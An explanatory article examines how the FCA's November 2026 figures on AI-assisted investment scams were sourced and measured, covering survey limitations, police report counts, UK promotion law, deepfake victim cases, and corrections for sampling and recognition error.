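# The FCA's November 2026 figures on AI-generated investment promotions and how they were measured

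## What the FCA published and where each number came from

On 26 November 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms and markets in the UK, issued a press release about investment scams that use artificial intelligence (AI). Its figures came from a survey of the public and from fraud reports, which are the accounts victims give when they report a crime. In the survey, 33% of UK adults said they had seen an investment promotion in the past year that they believed used AI. An investment promotion is any advert, message or post that invites people to invest, lawful or not. Fraud reports mentioning AI rose by nearly 400% in a year, from 193 to 956, and victims of investment fraud lost £28,188 on average.

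Trade press headlines combined two separate figures. Professional Adviser's *FCA sounds alarm as AI investment scams rise nearly 400%* (2026) had the subheading "Fraud victims lose £28,000 on average", and Investment Week (2026) ran a story by the same reporter, Jack Roach, under the same headline. The number of reports in which victims mentioned AI rose by nearly 400%. That number can rise because there are more AI scams, because more victims suspect AI, or because more of them come forward. The £28,000 is an average for investment fraud of every kind, but the headline and subheading together imply that AI scams cost their victims £28,000 each, which the FCA did not say. Roach also credited the report counts to "the FCA's research", but they came from the City of London Police, who had published them twelve weeks earlier.

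### The FCA, the City of London Police and Report Fraud

The FCA authorises firms to offer particular financial services in the UK, supervises them and takes enforcement action against those that break its rules. Its three aims are market integrity, competition and consumer protection. People who run fake investment schemes often lack FCA authorisation or use the name of a real firm that has it, so this kind of fraud concerns the FCA. But the FCA does not run the national service to which victims report fraud.

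That job belongs to the City of London Police, which polices London's financial district and leads on fraud nationally. Its reporting service, Report Fraud, replaced Action Fraud on 4 December 2025. The Serious Fraud Office's notice *Report Fraud* describes a contact centre and an online tool through which victims can report fraud and cyber crime. Staff review the reports, decide which to send to a police force and update the victims. The City of London Police also study the reports in bulk to identify criminals' methods, and this work produced the counts of reports mentioning AI.

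Report Fraud covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland. People in Scotland call Police Scotland instead, as Report Fraud explained when the service opened.

Action Fraud took the reports for the first eight months of the 2025/26 financial year, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026, before Report Fraud replaced it. Action Fraud also took all 193 reports from 2024/25, although the FCA described both years' totals as reports "to Report Fraud". A new form or new questions can change what victims mention. The police did not split the 956 reports from 2025/26 into those from before and after the switch in their public statement, so it is hard to tell whether the new service contributed to the rise.

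### The figures and their sources

The survey answers and the average loss in the table below follow the release as it appears in Actuarial Post's *Check the firm before you invest as AI scams rise*. The descriptions of the two report counts follow the police's account in Report Fraud's *City of London Police intelligence assessment highlights emerging fraud trends*.

| Figure | Who or what it counts | Period | Area | Source |
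|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | Adults who say they have seen an investment promotion that they believe used AI | The year before the survey | UK | Survey answer, FCA research |
| 56% | Under-35s who believe they have seen one | The year before the survey | UK | Survey answer, FCA research |
| 62% | Adults who say they could identify an investment scam that used AI | When surveyed | UK | Survey answer, FCA research |
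| 74% | Under-35s who say they could identify one | When surveyed | UK | Survey answer, FCA research |
| 49% | Adults who think they could tell whether AI had generated or altered a video or voice recording of a well-known person | When surveyed | UK | Survey answer, FCA research |
| 38% | Under-35s who would check that a firm is FCA-authorised before investing | When surveyed | UK | Survey answer, FCA research |
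| 73% | Over-65s who would make that check | When surveyed | UK | Survey answer, FCA research |
| 193 | Fraud reports in which the victim identified AI as a factor | 2024/25 | England, Wales and Northern Ireland | Fraud reports, City of London Police |
| 956 | Fraud reports in which the victim identified AI as a factor | 2025/26 | England, Wales and Northern Ireland | Fraud reports, City of London Police |
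| £28,188 | Average loss of investment fraud victims, with or without AI | 2025/26 | Probably England, Wales and Northern Ireland | Fraud reports, probably City of London Police |

Survey respondents who thought they had seen a fake promotion featuring a well-known person most often named Martin Lewis, the consumer champion. The FCA gave no figure for this answer.

The survey percentages describe people, most of whom have presumably lost nothing, while the police counts are of reports from people who believe they are victims of a crime. When the FCA launched Firm Checker, its online tool for looking up firms, it equated 1.5% of UK adults with around 800,000 people. That implies an adult population of about 53 million, so a third of adults, the share who believe they have seen an AI promotion, is between 17 and 18 million people. The police count is 956 reports. The two figures are compatible,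 since seeing an advert is not the same as losing money to it and many victims never report, but neither can be calculated from the other.

The survey and the police counts also cover different areas and periods. The survey covers the whole UK, but the police counts leave out Scotland. The survey question about promotions covered the year before each person answered. If people answered in autumn 2026, that year began in autumn 2025 and overlaps by only about six months with the police year, which ended in March 2026. A promotion seen in summer 2026 could count towards the 33%, but a report about it would not be included in the 956.

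The FCA and the police also disagree about what the 193 and 956 reports cover. The FCA called them reports "of investment fraud" that mention suspected use of AI. The police gave the same two numbers for all reports in which victims identified AI as a factor, and said that investment fraud made up the largest share. They also mentioned reports from victims who believed that criminals had used cloned voices to get past telephone banking security, which is not investment fraud. The FCA most likely narrowed the description when it reused the numbers, so the table uses the wider description from the police, who hold the reports and counted them. The number of investment fraud reports mentioning AI in 2025/26 was therefore probably below 956.

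The source of the £28,188 is less certain, but it was probably police reports. The FCA named no source for it in the body of the release, though the figure comes straight after the Report Fraud counts and covers the same financial year. The police did not mention it in their September statement. In Report Fraud's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026), the City of London Police gave totals for the calendar year 2025 of 34,673 investment fraud reports and £879.8 million in losses, or about £25,400 a report. That is close to £28,188, given that the two periods are three months apart.

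The survey is the least documented of the sources. The FCA usually puts details of its research in the notes to editors at the end of a release. The notes to *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, which the FCA published earlier in 2026, give the survey platform (Attest), the date (24 July 2026) and the sample (666 people in the UK aged 18 to 40). Actuarial Post printed the November release without any such notes, and the text itself doesn't give the survey company, sample size or fieldwork date. Investment Week listed Kantar, a market research company, among the keywords for its story. Kantar may well have run the survey, but a keyword is weak evidence. The missing sample size matters most for the age splits, because the figures for under-35s and over-65s come from only part of the sample and are therefore less precise than the 33% for all adults.

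### From the police assessment to the FCA release

The report counts first came out on 3 September 2026, when the City of London Police published their first Report Fraud Annual Assessment, a review of victims' reports from 2025/26. In an accompanying statement, they said that reports identifying AI had risen by 395% and that losses connected with those reports had grown from £1.2 million to £9.6 million.

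The police, drawing on victims' accounts, said criminals had used AI-generated videos, cloned voices, manipulated images, fake websites and chatbots, mostly to make familiar types of fraud more convincing. Victims often described a video in which a trusted public figure appeared to endorse an investment. One victim invested after seeing what looked like a celebrity promoting an opportunity on social media. The fraudsters showed this person a trading platform with apparent profits and encouraged further payments. The victim did not recognise the use of AI at the time, and only later came across warnings that the endorsement was probably AI-generated and part of a scam. A victim who never saw such a warning might have reported the same fraud without mentioning AI.

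On 26 November the FCA presented the police counts alongside its own new survey. *Check the firm before you invest, FCA warns, as AI scams rise* (FCA, 2026) led with the new 33% figure. The near-400% rise was almost three months old by then, and the FCA had rounded it up from the police's 395%.

The FCA gave the average loss for investment fraud as a whole, £28,188, and left out the £9.6 million in losses connected with AI. In the text that Actuarial Post reproduced, this average comes directly after the sentence about 956 reports mentioning AI, with no explanation that it covers a much wider group of victims. Each sentence is clear about its subject, or nearly so, but putting them together makes it easy to connect them as Roach did in Professional Adviser, where the rise in AI reports and the loss of "the average victim" became parts of a single finding. Some of the confusion in the coverage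 therefore began with the way the FCA arranged its figures.

### What the release was for

The FCA wanted people to check a firm before handing over money. The title opens with that instruction, and the text ends with directions for using Firm Checker. Sheree Howard, the FCA's executive director of authorisations, gave the reason: "AI makes creating online scams easier and harder for people to identify." She extended the advice beyond investments to pensions, loans and other financial services.

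The FCA advises people to search Firm Checker to see whether a firm is authorised for the service on offer, since permission for one service does not necessarily cover another. They should then contact the firm using the details listed there, because the phone number or link in a promotion may lead to an impostor. Firm Checker also lists firms that the FCA knows are operating without authorisation.

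The survey questions closely fit a campaign about checking firms. The FCA asked people whether they could spot an AI scam and whether they would look up a firm. It drew attention to the contrast in the data that is most useful for such a campaign, which is that under-35s are more confident than adults as a whole and more likely to believe they have seen an AI promotion, but much less likely than over-65s to look up a firm.

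When the police published the 193 and the 956, they asked victims to come forward, saying that every report adds to what they know about criminals' methods. The FCA uses the same counts in its release to show that the threat is growing. The counts have no direct bearing on the advice to look a firm up, because the police did not say how many of the 956 reports involved an unauthorised firm, or how many of those victims could have avoided their loss by checking.

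## What counts as an investment promotion that used AI

The FCA's 33% figure depends only on whether people judged an advert to be an investment promotion and whether they thought someone had used AI to make it. Whether the advert is a scam is a separate question. The promotions behind the figure were not necessarily scams, since a lawful investment company can write its adverts with a chatbot. Fraudsters can also fake a news story without any AI.

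The FCA was inconsistent about how much AI a promotion has to contain. For the headline figure, it referred to promotions that people believe "used" AI, but its sentence about under-35s, as reprinted by Actuarial Post, refers to an "AI-generated" promotion. An advert with a human presenter and an AI-written script used AI, but few people would call it AI-generated. Both percentages probably come from the same question, and the release does not include that question's wording. The release also does not define an investment promotion, so readers cannot tell whether respondents had any guidance beyond the everyday meaning of the words.

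### The legal definition and who may issue a promotion

The UK legal term for an investment promotion is "financial promotion". The FCA's *Approving financial promotions* defines this as an invitation or inducement to engage in investment activity, communicated in the course of business. Print, broadcast and online adverts can qualify, as can brochures, emails, websites and social media posts.

The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, Section 21* (2000) bans investment promotions unless an authorised firm issues them or approves their content, or one of the Treasury's exemptions applies, such as the one for journalists. Since February 2024 a firm has generally needed specific permission from the FCA to approve other people's promotions. It must also confirm that each promotion is "fair, clear and not misleading".

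The ban covers promotions from abroad that can have an effect in the UK, and since 2023 the definition of an investment has expressly included cryptoassets. Both points matter because the scams in this section often involve cryptocurrency and callers who say they are overseas. According to the official notes to the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, changing technology had already made adverts and unsolicited calls harder to tell apart. Section 21 covers both, so a fraudster can breach it by posting a video and again by phoning the people who respond.

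To decide whether something is an invitation or inducement, the FCA's *PERG 8.4 Invitation or inducement* recommends asking whether a reasonable observer would conclude that the communicator meant to persuade someone to invest and that the communication itself is an attempt to do so. A list of past share prices would not meet this test. Neither would an advert that presents a company as an expert in investment management, because it only encourages people to get in touch. An advert would meet it if it told people to make their fortune by investing in securities and offered to help them do it. Survey respondents are unlikely to make such fine distinctions, and some may have counted a general advert for an investment company's brand.

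A fake news interview in which a celebrity recommends an investment would almost certainly meet the FCA's test, even though it looks like journalism. The test takes account of all the circumstances, and the interview's purpose is to get viewers to hand over money.

Section 21 does not mention AI. An authorised firm can use AI to make a promotion. An unauthorised person's advert breaks the law, even if it features a real actor, unless an authorised firm has approved it or an exemption applies.

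Breaking this law is also different from running a scam. *Investment scams surge*, Lipson's article for the consumer organisation Which?, described a grey area of social media influencers who sell courses on getting rich or promote investments, sometimes illegally because they lack FCA authorisation. Much of this material is poor advice about real products. In October 2026, *Scams in plain sight* (Lipson, 2026) reported that adverts from firms on the FCA's warning list were appearing on social media and search engines. The list gives people a strong reason to avoid a firm, but it does not show whether the firm used AI in its adverts.

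### How fraudsters use AI

Victims told Report Fraud about AI-generated videos of public figures. These videos are deepfakes, which are video, audio or images made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to say or do something they did not. Voice cloning imitates how a particular person speaks, and can be used in a deepfake video or on its own in a phone call.

Researchers for Which?'s *Big Tech failing to protect millions* found two such videos on YouTube. In one, an AI-generated Keir Starmer, then prime minister, gave the impression that the government backed a fraudulent scheme and that the scheme carried almost no risk. In the other, an AI-generated Martin Lewis appeared to back up Starmer's assurances.

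People tend to encounter fake websites and chatbots after responding to an advert. A website can imitate a news outlet or a trading platform. Chatbots help fraudsters talk to many people at once. ASIS, an association for security professionals, quoted the FBI's warning that investment scammers use AI to "quickly generate thousands of conversations", each of which looks different to the person receiving it. A plain text advert made without AI could lead to one of these conversations. The fraud would then involve AI even though the promotion did not, and a victim could truthfully mention AI to the police after answering "no" to a survey question about AI in promotions.

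The National Assessment Centre (2026), part of the UK's National Crime Agency, judged that criminals were using generative AI to improve existing kinds of fraud rather than to invent new ones. It found that investment fraudsters use it to make videos and websites that attract as many people as possible, whereas frauds against large businesses can involve a deepfake made for a single employee. In a February 2024 deepfake fraud that involved no investment promotion, criminals imitated a finance worker's colleagues in a video meeting and obtained a transfer of £20 million.

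Reaching a large audience with fake adverts costs little. *How crypto investment scammers peddle celebrity deepfakes online with ease* (Cavaglieri, 2025), another Which? article, cited research by the media research firm Fenimore Harper into fake adverts about Starmer on Meta's platforms. Rogue advertisers had spent £21,000 in a month on more than 250 adverts, which reached up to 891,834 people at a little over 2p each.

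### From the advert to the loss

Cavaglieri also told the story of Karen (not her real name), a 61-year-old former police officer from Belfast. In February 2025 Karen saw a Facebook advert that showed Starmer and the broadcaster Piers Morgan discussing investment bonds. Later that day she saw a video in which Martin Lewis seemed to promote the same bonds. She thought both were real news and entered her contact details.

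Within days, two men who called themselves bond traders phoned Karen and offered to manage cryptocurrency investments for her. They said the money would be tied up for about a week, and she could withdraw any profit before deciding whether to invest again. She was very short of money because ill health had stopped her working. She made the first payments with her credit card.

The callers then told her that she would have to invest a little more before she could withdraw even her own money. They helped her open an account with Crypto.com, a cryptocurrency exchange, and asked her to open AnyDesk, a remote access program through which they could see how much money she had. They asked for another £2,000, all she had, and said they could not release any funds until she paid. When one of them heard her sob, he told her she was just emotional and promised to help, and she sent the money.

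Karen's bank, Halifax, had warned her about scams when she made the transfers. She contacted the bank and the police only after the fraudster urged her to take out a loan. By then she had lost £2,350.

She got back the £350 she had paid by card, but Halifax refused to refund the £2,000. The bank said the UK's mandatory reimbursement rules did not apply because she had sent the money to an account in her own name that she could access. Halifax agreed to cover the loss after Which? contacted the companies involved.

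The deepfakes persuaded Karen to leave her contact details. As far as her account shows, the fraudsters then relied on phone calls, remote access and emotional pressure, none of which requires AI.

Many investment frauds also involve a trading platform that displays false profits, as in the police's example of the celebrity video. Fraudsters who control the platform can show any balance, and a rising one makes a further payment look sensible. A man who lost more than £162,000 told Which? that the scammers had shown him how their investment website worked and let him choose a scheme. They then encouraged him to invest much more and to take out loans. He had found them through a fake BBC article, and Cavaglieri does not mention AI in describing the case.

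Victims may discover the fraud weeks or months after their first payment, or never. The City of London Police attributed a 31% rise in reports of investment fraud in 2025 partly to when victims realise what has happened, according to Police Professional's *Rising cost of investment fraud revealed* (2026).

The first step can be convincing, as in another Which? case that Lipson reported in 2026. Kate (also not her real name), a retiree from Yorkshire, saw an Instagram video that seemed to come from *Question Time*, the BBC's political debate programme. The video showed the politician Nigel Farage accusing Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, of hiding from the public that they could earn millions by investing. Bailey stormed off as the audience cheered, and Farage gave out a phone number. Kate believed the video was genuine and decided to act quickly.

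Kate spoke to a man who said he was in Amsterdam, and then to "Daniel", supposedly in Munich, who represented a trading website called KnightPips. She paid £200 by credit card to trade currencies. The next day Daniel told her that the Iran war was driving up oil prices and encouraged her to invest in oil. Like Karen's callers, he had an explanation ready when Kate asked why KnightPips was not registered with the FCA. He said it could not be, because it traded in US dollars. He also warned her that her bank would probably advise against the investment.

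Kate tried to send £17,000, but Daniel said it had not arrived. By then she had doubts, and her bank stopped the payments. She has not recovered the £200, and she is at risk of identity fraud because she sent copies of her driving licence and proof of address. She learned only afterwards that Farage had not been on *Question Time* for more than a year. The FCA later warned that KnightPips was operating in the UK without authorisation.

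### Why respondents named Martin Lewis

Lewis appeared in the adverts that deceived Karen, and he was also the well-known person whom the FCA's respondents most often named from fake promotions. The City of London Police examined 537 reports from 2024 of fraudsters impersonating public figures. They found that 44% involved Lewis and thought the likely reason was his reputation as a trusted financial expert. Which?'s list of frequently imitated people also includes Starmer, Morgan, Farage, Elon Musk and Richard Branson.

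The survey and the police reports agree, so fraudsters probably do use Lewis more than other people. But neither source shows how often they use AI. The FCA's finding was about "fake" promotions, which would include an advert that paired an ordinary photograph of Lewis with an invented quotation. Lewis may also be overcounted, because people are more likely to remember a fake Martin Lewis than a fake fund manager they have never heard of.

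### Four hard cases

The table applies the questions about AI and fraud to four adverts that invite people to invest. The last column is a judgement about what a typical viewer would conclude from the advert alone.

| Advert | Did someone use AI to make it? | Is it a scam? | Would a respondent say it used AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lawful firm's advert with text written by AI | Yes | No | Probably not |
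| An advert for an "AI trading bot", made without AI | No | Often, but not necessarily | Quite possibly |
| A genuine celebrity clip that a fraudster has edited by hand | No | Yes | Probably, if they notice something wrong |
| A deepfake that the viewer takes for real | Yes | Yes | No |

AI-written text looks much like other advertising copy, so most people would have no reason to suspect that the lawful firm had used AI. They might suspect it if the advert had an AI-generated picture with obvious flaws. Anyone who noticed the AI could correctly count the advert towards the 33%, although nobody had tried to defraud them.

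Adverts for trading bots are hard to classify because AI is the product being advertised. Cavaglieri described a fake BBC interview about an AI investment tool that supposedly needed only £200 to start, and adverts for "Quantum AI", a scam that Which? first reported in 2024. Some of those adverts linked to pages with deepfakes. But a fraudster could sell the same product with a few lines of text and a stock photograph, and the bot itself may not exist. A respondent who remembers an advert with "AI" in large letters could easily say that it used AI.

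To make the edited clip, a fraudster might take a real interview in which Lewis praises a savings account and cut it so that he seems to praise a fake investment scheme. This requires only ordinary editing software. The clip misleads people just as a deepfake does, and a viewer who has heard about deepfakes and notices an awkward cut will probably blame AI.

Kate's experience illustrates the last case. When she phoned the number in the Farage video, she thought it was a real broadcast, so she would not have counted it as a promotion that used AI. She would have counted it after discovering the fraud. Someone who believed the same video but scrolled past may never find out that it was fake, and would still answer "no" if it was the only such promotion they had seen.

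## The one-third figure: what people believe they have seen

In the FCA's survey, 33% of UK adults said they had seen an investment promotion in the past year that they believed used AI. Among under-35s, the share was 56%. These are percentages of people rather than adverts, so someone who noticed one such advert all year adds as much to the 33% as someone who noticed one every day. Respondents were also reporting what they believed about adverts they remembered, and nobody could check whether AI had been used.

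The FCA worded its opening sentence carefully on this point, using both "say" and "believe". Later in the release, in the text that Actuarial Post printed, it called under-35s "the most exposed", which is a stronger claim than the survey supports. Under-35s are more likely than adults as a whole to think they have seen such a promotion, but this may be because they see more of them or because they are quicker to suspect AI.

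The text has no figure for people aged 35 and over, but under-35s make up about 28% of UK adults. If 56% of under-35s and 33% of all adults said yes, then about 24% of people aged 35 and over did (0.28 × 56 + 0.72 × 24 ≈ 33). By this rough estimate, younger adults were more than twice as likely to report seeing an AI promotion.

### What the FCA disclosed about its surveys

The FCA did not name the survey company in the text that Actuarial Post printed, though the keywords on Investment Week's story suggest that it was Kantar. That text also omits the sample size, dates, mode (online, by phone or in person), weighting and question wording, none of which have turned up elsewhere. Readers need the sample size to calculate a margin of error, and the mode and weighting to tell which kinds of people the survey reached too often or too rarely. The wording could matter even more. If the only possible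 answers were "yes" and "no", people who half remembered something had to pick one, whereas a "not sure" option would have kept many of them out of the 33%.

The FCA created the web page for its release on 24 November 2026, two days before publishing the release. The interviews had almost certainly finished by then, so each respondent's "past year" began no later than November 2025.

The FCA disclosed more about its Attest survey of 24 July 2026 than about the November survey, whose sample it described only as "UK adults". According to the notes, the 666 Attest respondents were aged 18 to 40, and all owned investments or would consider buying some in the next 12 months. The FCA reported that 56% trusted AI tools, compared with 47% for TV and radio and 29% for social media influencers. These figures apply to young people interested in investing, not to everyone their age.

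The July notes also leave out the weighting and the question wording. But they give enough detail to calculate a margin of error, about 4 points either way for the 56%, and they show that all the answers came in on a single day.

The figures 56%, 38% and 73% appear in both releases by coincidence and measure different things in each. For example, one 56% is the share of young investors who trusted AI tools in July, while the other is the share of under-35s who believe they have seen an AI promotion.

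According to the July findings, four in five of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing. If the November survey did not define "investment promotion", someone who had asked a chatbot for ideas might have counted its recommendation as a promotion that used AI.

### Sampling error

Two surveys that ask the same question in the same week will get slightly different results, because they reach different people. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a margin of error:

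margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the reported share, written as a decimal, and n is the number of respondents. If the survey company picks people at random, the result will be within one margin of the true figure about 95 times in 100. For 33% and 1,000 respondents, p × (1 − p) is 0.33 × 0.67, or 0.2211. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives 0.0149, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.029, or about 3 percentage points.

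The sample sizes in the table are assumptions. National polls often have 1,000 or 2,000 respondents, and a sample of 1,000 that matched the adult population would include about 280 under-35s.

| Result | Assumed respondents | Margin of error | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% of adults | 1,000 | 2.9 points | 30% to 36% |
| 33% of adults | 2,000 | 2.1 points | 31% to 35% |
| 56% of under-35s | 280 | 5.8 points | 50% to 62% |
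| 56% of under-35s | 560 | 4.1 points | 52% to 60% |

Three percentage points of about 53 million adults is 1.6 million people. With a sample of 1,000, the estimate of how many would say yes would therefore range from 16 to 19 million.

In a survey of 1,000, the estimated 32-point gap between under-35s and everyone else would have a margin of error of about 7 points, so chance does not explain it.

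Weighting usually makes the margins of error somewhat wider. A survey company that reached too few young men, for example, gives more weight to the answers of those it did reach, so the result depends more on fewer people. If weighting made 1,000 responses only as precise as 700 unweighted ones, the margin for the 33% would grow from 2.9 to 3.5 points. The FCA's "a third" would still be a fair description of what people said.

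### Online panels and a year's memory

The formula accounts only for chance variation between samples, and it assumes that respondents were chosen at random. Many commercial surveys instead use online panels, whose members have signed up to answer questions, usually for small rewards. If the FCA used a panel in November, its respondents probably spent more time online than the average adult and saw more online adverts. Weighting by age or region would not fully correct this, because a 70-year-old on a panel may well use the internet far more than other 70-year-olds.

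Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose that half of adults are heavy internet users, that 45% of them would say they had seen an AI promotion, and that 21% of the other half would say so. The correct figure for all adults would be 33%. If heavy users made up 65% of the panel, the survey would produce nearly 37%. A larger sample from the same panel would reduce the margin of error but still produce nearly 37%.

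The FCA already avoids much of this problem in Financial Lives, its survey of UK adults and their finances, by selecting addresses at random and inviting people by post. The 2024 edition had 17,950 respondents, according to the FCA's notes to the launch of Firm Checker. With simple random sampling, a sample of that size would reduce the margin of error for a result of 33% to about 0.7 points. The survey also covers adverts and promotional messages for financial products that people have seen or heard in the last 12 months, including online, so a question about AI would fit easily. People who ignore the invitation may still differ from those who respond.

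No sampling method can correct for errors in people's memories. A respondent in autumn 2026 may have forgotten a video they scrolled past the previous winter, and such forgetting lowers the 33%. People also misdate what they remember, and may place an advert from eighteen months earlier within the past year. Survey researchers call this telescoping, and it raises the figure. It is hard to say which effect is larger, especially for a subject that has been in the news as much as deepfakes have.

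People can remember an AI promotion because they saw it in news coverage or a warning. MoneySavingExpert (2026), the consumer website that Martin Lewis founded, illustrated a blog post about fake Lewis adverts with an AI-generated example, labelled as fake. A reader who later took the FCA's survey could correctly remember seeing an AI-generated picture of Lewis in a scam advert, although no scammer had ever shown them one.

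### Correcting for mistaken belief

Whether respondents were right about AI matters far more to the 33% than sampling error does. Some people will have seen an AI promotion without realising it, and others will have suspected AI where there was none. Medical researchers face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and their correction works here too. It needs two rates:

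- Sensitivity is the share of people who did see an AI promotion in the past year and say that they did.
- Specificity is the share of people who did not see one and say that they did not.

The people who answer "yes" consist of those who saw an AI promotion and recognised it, plus those who saw none but think they did. As an equation:

reported share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

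Solving this for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the reported share is 33% and sensitivity and specificity are both 70%, the true share is (0.33 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.40, or 7.5%. If sensitivity is instead 40% and specificity 95%, the true share is 0.28 / 0.35, or 80%.

The table applies the formula to an imaginary survey of 2,000 adults, 660 of whom (33%) said yes. All the rates are illustrative because the true ones are unknown.

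| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share | Saw one and said yes | Saw none but said yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 7.5% | 105 | 555 |
| 60% | 90% | 46% | 552 | 108 |
| 40% | 95% | 80% | 640 | 20 |

If 70% of people who saw an AI promotion recognised it, and 70% of those who saw none correctly said so, only 150 of the 2,000 people would have seen one, and 105 of them would have said yes. Of the other 1,850, 555 would have said yes by mistake, so most of the 33% who said yes would be wrong. If the two rates were 40% and 95%, nearly everyone who said yes would be right, and a further 960 people would have seen an AI promotion without recognising it.

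The reported 33% limits how low sensitivity and specificity can be, assuming that people who saw an AI promotion are more likely to say yes than people who did not. Specificity must be at least 67%, since otherwise false suspicion alone would push the result above 33%. Sensitivity must be at least 33%, or the result could not be that high even if every adult had seen an AI promotion. Within those limits, the true share of adults who saw one could be anything from zero to 100%.

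The correction also magnifies sampling error, because it divides the margin of error by the same denominator. For a survey of 1,000 people with both rates at 70%, the margin grows from 2.9 points to 7.3, so the corrected figure of 7.5% could be from almost nothing to about 15%. Small changes in the assumed rates matter as much. If specificity were 75% rather than 70%, the corrected figure would be nearly 18%.

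The age split narrows the range of possible specificities a little. Only about 24% of people aged 35 and over said yes, so their specificity must be at least about 76%. If it were 70%, at least 30% of them would have said yes even if none had seen an AI promotion. Specificity could still be 70% on average across all ages, but only if under-35s were much more likely to suspect AI where there is none.

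A difference in suspicion would have to be very large to explain the whole gap between the age groups. Suppose that 20% of each group really saw an AI promotion and that 70% of those people recognised it. For 56% of under-35s to say yes, more than half of those who had seen none would have to believe wrongly that they had. Among people aged 35 and over, that share would be about one in eight. Such a difference is possible, but it seems more likely that under-35s do see more of these promotions, as the FCA assumed.

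### How false suspicions add up over a year

People who are very good at judging individual adverts can still have a specificity of only 67% over a year. If someone sees 40 investment promotions in that time, none of them made with AI, and has a 1% chance of wrongly suspecting AI in each, their chance of making no mistakes is 0.99 to the power of 40, or 67%. A third of such people would tell the FCA that they believed they had seen an AI promotion, which matches the survey's result even though none of them had seen one.

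This assumes each advert is a separate test. In practice, some people are suspicious of most adverts and others of hardly any, so the mistakes would be concentrated among fewer people and the share would be lower.

Repeated exposure also raises sensitivity. A person who sees ten deepfakes in a year, with a 10% chance of recognising each, has a 65% chance of recognising at least one. Frequent targets of AI scams may therefore answer the survey correctly even if most deepfakes fool them. Experiments measure how well people judge one advert at a time, so their results cannot be used directly in the correction formula.

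### How well people recognise AI adverts

Public First's *1 in 4 UK adults say they have lost money to a scam advert* describes an experiment in which people saw a mix of real adverts for Revolut, a financial technology company, and fakes built with off-the-shelf AI tools. On average, participants judged five in eight correctly (the published text has "fine in eight", presumably a misprint), compared with the four in eight expected from random guessing. More than half flagged at least one real advert as a scam.

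The second result again shows how quickly mistakes add up. If each person saw four genuine adverts and had a 16% chance of misjudging each one, half of them would make at least one mistake.

An average of five in eight is not enough to work out sensitivity and specificity separately. If half the adverts were fake, the two rates would add up to 125%, but people could have recognised 55% of the fakes and 70% of the genuine adverts, or 40% and 85%. As an illustration, correcting the FCA's 33% with the first pair gives a true share of 12%, while the second pair gives 72%. To be useful here, a study would need to report errors on real and AI-made adverts separately.

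Public First's test also differed from ordinary browsing. Participants knew that some of the adverts were fake and looked for signs of it, so they probably mistook more genuine adverts for fakes, and may have caught more of the fakes, than they would while scrolling through social media. They were judging whether an advert was a scam, not whether it was made with AI.

Even so, the experiment gives reason to doubt that people who believe they have seen AI are nearly always right. In the same research, 51% of UK adults said they saw adverts online that they suspected were scams "very often or fairly often". A person who already thinks an advert looks fake needs little evidence to conclude that AI was involved.

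The clues that people look for can mislead them too. MoneySavingExpert advised readers to watch for slightly unnatural speech, odd lip movements and messages that sound out of character. These are sensible warning signs, but a good deepfake may show none of them, and a poor connection can put a genuine speaker's lips out of sync with the sound.

### Why the FCA would still want to know

The FCA has reasons to ask what people believe, even if many of them are mistaken. Someone who thinks AI fakes are everywhere may ignore lawful promotions as well as fraudulent ones, which is bad for honest firms and for people who would benefit from investing. If most of the 33% were wrong, as in the example with both rates at 70%, widespread false suspicion would itself be a problem for a regulator that wants people to be able to trust financial adverts. The same belief may make people more willing to listen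 to the FCA's advice about checking firms.

Some respondents were certainly right, because AI-made promotions featuring Lewis do circulate. The employee who maintains MoneySavingExpert's guide to fake Lewis adverts reported a big jump in deepfake videos made by manipulating clips of Lewis speaking. Readers had sent in many of them. Staff at Lewis's own website can judge these videos better than most people, since they can find out whether he made a recording. They did not publish a count, though, and the jump could partly reflect readers becoming more alert.

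The 33% could also be too low. People who are completely fooled by a deepfake don't report having seen one. Kate, for example, would not have reported the fake *Question Time* video before she discovered the fraud. This problem grows as deepfakes improve. Suppose that 80% of adults see an AI promotion each year and specificity stays at 95%. If sensitivity fell from 60% to 40% because deepfakes became more convincing, the reported share would drop from 49% to 33%. The FCA would see an apparent improvement, even though people were just as exposed and less able to notice.

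Repeating the survey would help only if the errors stayed about the same. A rise in the reported share would then indicate a larger rise in actual exposure. With both rates at 70%, an increase from 33% to 40% would mean the true share had risen by 17.5 points. With 1,000 respondents each time, a change of less than about 4 points in the reported share could be chance. To find out whether the errors had changed, the FCA could show respondents a few adverts of known origin in each survey and record how many real and AI-made ones they misjudged.

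## The nearly 400% rise: fraud reports that mention AI

Victims identified AI as a factor in 193 fraud reports in 2024/25 and 956 in 2025/26. The number of these reports rose by 763, or 395%, so there were almost five times as many in the second year as in the first.

The percentage is so large partly because the starting number was so small. The City of London Police counted 25,843 reports of investment fraud in 2024, and another 763 would have raised that total by only 3%. Small counts also vary by chance from year to year, but far too little to matter here. If victims report independently, the 95% confidence interval for the rise is about 320% to 480%.

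### How a report enters the count

For a fraud to be counted, the victim has to realise it happened, report it online or by phone, and say or suspect in the report that the criminals used AI. The police then have to find that report among all the others. Action Fraud recorded 299,046 fraud offences in the year to March 2025, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS), so about one in 1,550 mentioned AI.

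In their statement, the police did not explain how they identified these reports. The reporting form may have asked about AI, staff may have searched the text for certain words, or analysts may have read the reports and decided which ones to count. The method affects the total, because a question about AI on the form would prompt people who would not otherwise have mentioned it, and some of them would be guessing.

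The results of a word search depend on which words are chosen. Dorset Police had no AI marker on their records when someone asked them for figures on crimes involving AI, so an employee searched crime summaries and log entries for the keywords in the request, which included "AI", "artificial intelligence" and "deepfake". The employee put a space on each side of "AI" to avoid finding it inside other words, such as "said" and "paid". But an exact search for "AI" with those spaces also misses "AI-generated" and any "AI" at the end of a sentence. The keywords would also miss a report from a victim who wrote only that "the video of Martin Lewis was fake".

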